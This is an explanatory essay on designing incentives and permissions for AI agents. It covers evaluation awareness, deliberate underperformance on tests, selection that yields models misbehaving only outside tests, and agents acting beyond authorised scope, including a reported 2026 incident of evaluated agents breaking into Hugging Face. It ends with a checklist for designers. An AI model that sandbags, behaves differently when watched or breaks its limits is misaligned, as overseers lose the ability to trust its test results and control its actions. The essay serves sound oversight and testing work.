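These experiments tested promises written in a prompt. The models could not tell whether the sponsor or the bonus existed, and they received nothing afterwards. A permission or a training reward could work where a promise does not, because a permission changes what an agent can do and a training reward changes the agent itself. Preferences also seem to show more clearly in what models choose than in how hard they work. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals,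 but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks.

None of these experiments attached a reward to one action and measured how large it had to be before the agent switched to that action. A company could run this test on the agent with a bias of 2, using projects that need 0 or 1. The theory predicts that as the reward for ordering 0 rises, the agent will first order 1 every time, then order what each project needs, and finally order 0 every time. The company can infer the agent's bias from the reward at which it starts ordering what each project needs. If the orders never change, or switch back and forth, the company has no basis for calculating rewards and should use permissions instead. The test is expensive if the rewards are training rewards, because each reward level needs its own training run.

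### Knowing that a test has consequences

To underperform on purpose, an agent must recognise a test and know what its score will lead to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since, which adds to the doubt raised earlier about Astra's clean record with OpenAI's planted targets.

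Wang and colleagues think this ability is less of a problem for their own study, because their models had to start the work they chose and no choice was obviously the right answer. They cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens (a few hundred words), but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a designer could exploit an agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested. Suppose an agent gains 2 by overspending on a real project but loses access worth 5 by overspending on a test. It will obey if it thinks the probability of a test is at least 2/7 (about 29%). If 40% of its projects are tests and it cannot tell them apart from real ones, it always obeys.

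Now suppose the agent can tell tests from real projects, with some errors. If its guesses are right 60% of the time, a project that looks real still has a 31% chance of being a test, so the agent obeys. If they are right 80% of the time, the chance falls to 14%, and the agent overspends on every project that looks real. More realistic tests, more frequent tests or a larger penalty would restore obedience.

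Selection can produce concealment without any of this reasoning. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Eighty behave well, 15 misbehave everywhere, and five misbehave only in situations that don't resemble tests. The developer's tests catch 14 of the 15, and it discards them. Of the six misbehaving models that remain, five misbehave only in situations that don't resemble tests, compared with five out of 20 before the tests.

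The right response depends on why the agent underperforms. If it does so because it expects a high score to bring restrictions, the company can change the rules or reward high scores. If selection produced the behaviour, announcing a new rule to the finished model may do nothing, although changing what the developer selects for would affect later models. In that case, searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of tests would find nothing.

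A company can check whether an agent responds to a test's consequences or only to its appearance by changing one at a time. First, it keeps the test the same but tells the agent in some runs that a high score will bring more access, and in others that it will bring less. If the scores differ between these runs, the agent is responding to the stated consequences. Then the company keeps the stated consequences the same and makes the test look more or less like real work. If only this second change affects behaviour, the agent is responding to the appearance of a test, which it could have learned to do without knowing what the score is for.

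### Blocking an action and discouraging it

In the theory, taking a prohibited action gives a reward of minus infinity. An instruction not to do something is much weaker, and at best works like a finite penalty. If an agent treats a rule in its prompt as a penalty of 5, the rule will stop it from signing a contract it values at 3 but not one it values at 20.

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set, most prominently in July, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

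Such incidents can happen in two ways, and the theory addresses only the first. An agent may disobey because the reward for obeying is too small, in which case a larger reward or penalty would help. Or the company may have believed that it had blocked an action when a password, a network connection or a software flaw still allowed it. The contract then assigns that action a reward of minus infinity that does not exist in practice, and changing the other rewards does not correct this.

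Su makes the same point about software design, arguing that the system that runs the agent's tools must enforce a permission, which can't just be stated in the prompt. In Su's design, an agent starts with read-only access and earns the right to draft documents, send messages and run code. Spending money and signing contracts always need a person's approval. Bergemann and colleagues mention similar systems that restrict an agent's tool calls and specify what should happen when the agent attempts a blocked call.

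To find out which problem it has, a company can remove the instruction from the prompt and ask the agent to do the forbidden thing in a sealed copy of the company's systems. If the agent succeeds, only the instruction was preventing it. The company should repeat the test many times, because agents can be persistent. A block that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The company should also record failed attempts during normal work. These do no harm, but they show what the agent would do if the block failed.

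### Are preferences the right description?

Bergemann and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it to an auction. An auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains produce their choices, and a company may likewise be able to steer an AI system without understanding its neural network. They also expect commercial pressure to make agents more consistent. As evidence about present systems, they cite Mazeika and colleagues and a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT models often passed economists' standard tests of consistency when dividing a budget.

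The critics raise different objections. Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is whether the values carry over to new cases. They also mention the view that a language model is a mixture of many possible characters with no single identity. Trhlik and colleagues hold that a model has a family of attitudes, one for each context. Zhou and Ackerman accept that models make coherent choices but deny that this shows the preferred outcomes motivate them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies typically measure preferences within one kind of task, or do not check whether those preferences explain behaviour in a strategically different one.

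Some of these objections do not undermine the theory. It does not require an agent to have motives in any deep sense, and a company that always uses the same prompt can ignore how the agent would behave under other prompts. The objection about new cases is more serious. A contract changes the agent's rewards, so the agent's choices under the old rewards must predict its choices under the new ones. The studies provide little evidence of this.

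How much this matters depends on the mechanism. A block on a payment system works whatever the agent prefers. A spending cap assumes only that the agent roughly tends to overspend, and the correlation of 0.96 between contexts suggests that such broad tendencies can be stable. Graded rewards depend on exact trade-offs, which varied much more. Peer scores also require the company to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and Bergemann and colleagues admit that present systems may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

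### A checklist for designers

1. Test the system that will do the job, with the same model version, prompt, tools and reasoning setting.
2. Offer it pairs of real tasks in both orders, and make it do the one it chooses. If its choices form many cycles or depend on the order, don't use a mechanism that relies on its preferences.
3. Repeat the choices under the test prompt and the work prompt. If they differ by more than rewording would explain, base the contract on the work prompt and leave a wide margin in the rewards.
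4. Raise the reward for one action in steps and look for the point at which the agent switches. If there is none, use permissions instead of graded rewards.
5. Change the announced consequences of a test, and separately change how realistic it looks. If either affects the score, do not treat a low score as proof of low ability.
6. Try to get past every prohibition in a sealed copy of the system, many times and without the instruction in the prompt. Enforce it in the tools, and record failed attempts.
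7. Before using peer scores, ask the agents to predict one another's reports. If different types make the same predictions, the scores cannot tell them apart.
8. Repeat these checks whenever the model, its prompt or its tools change.
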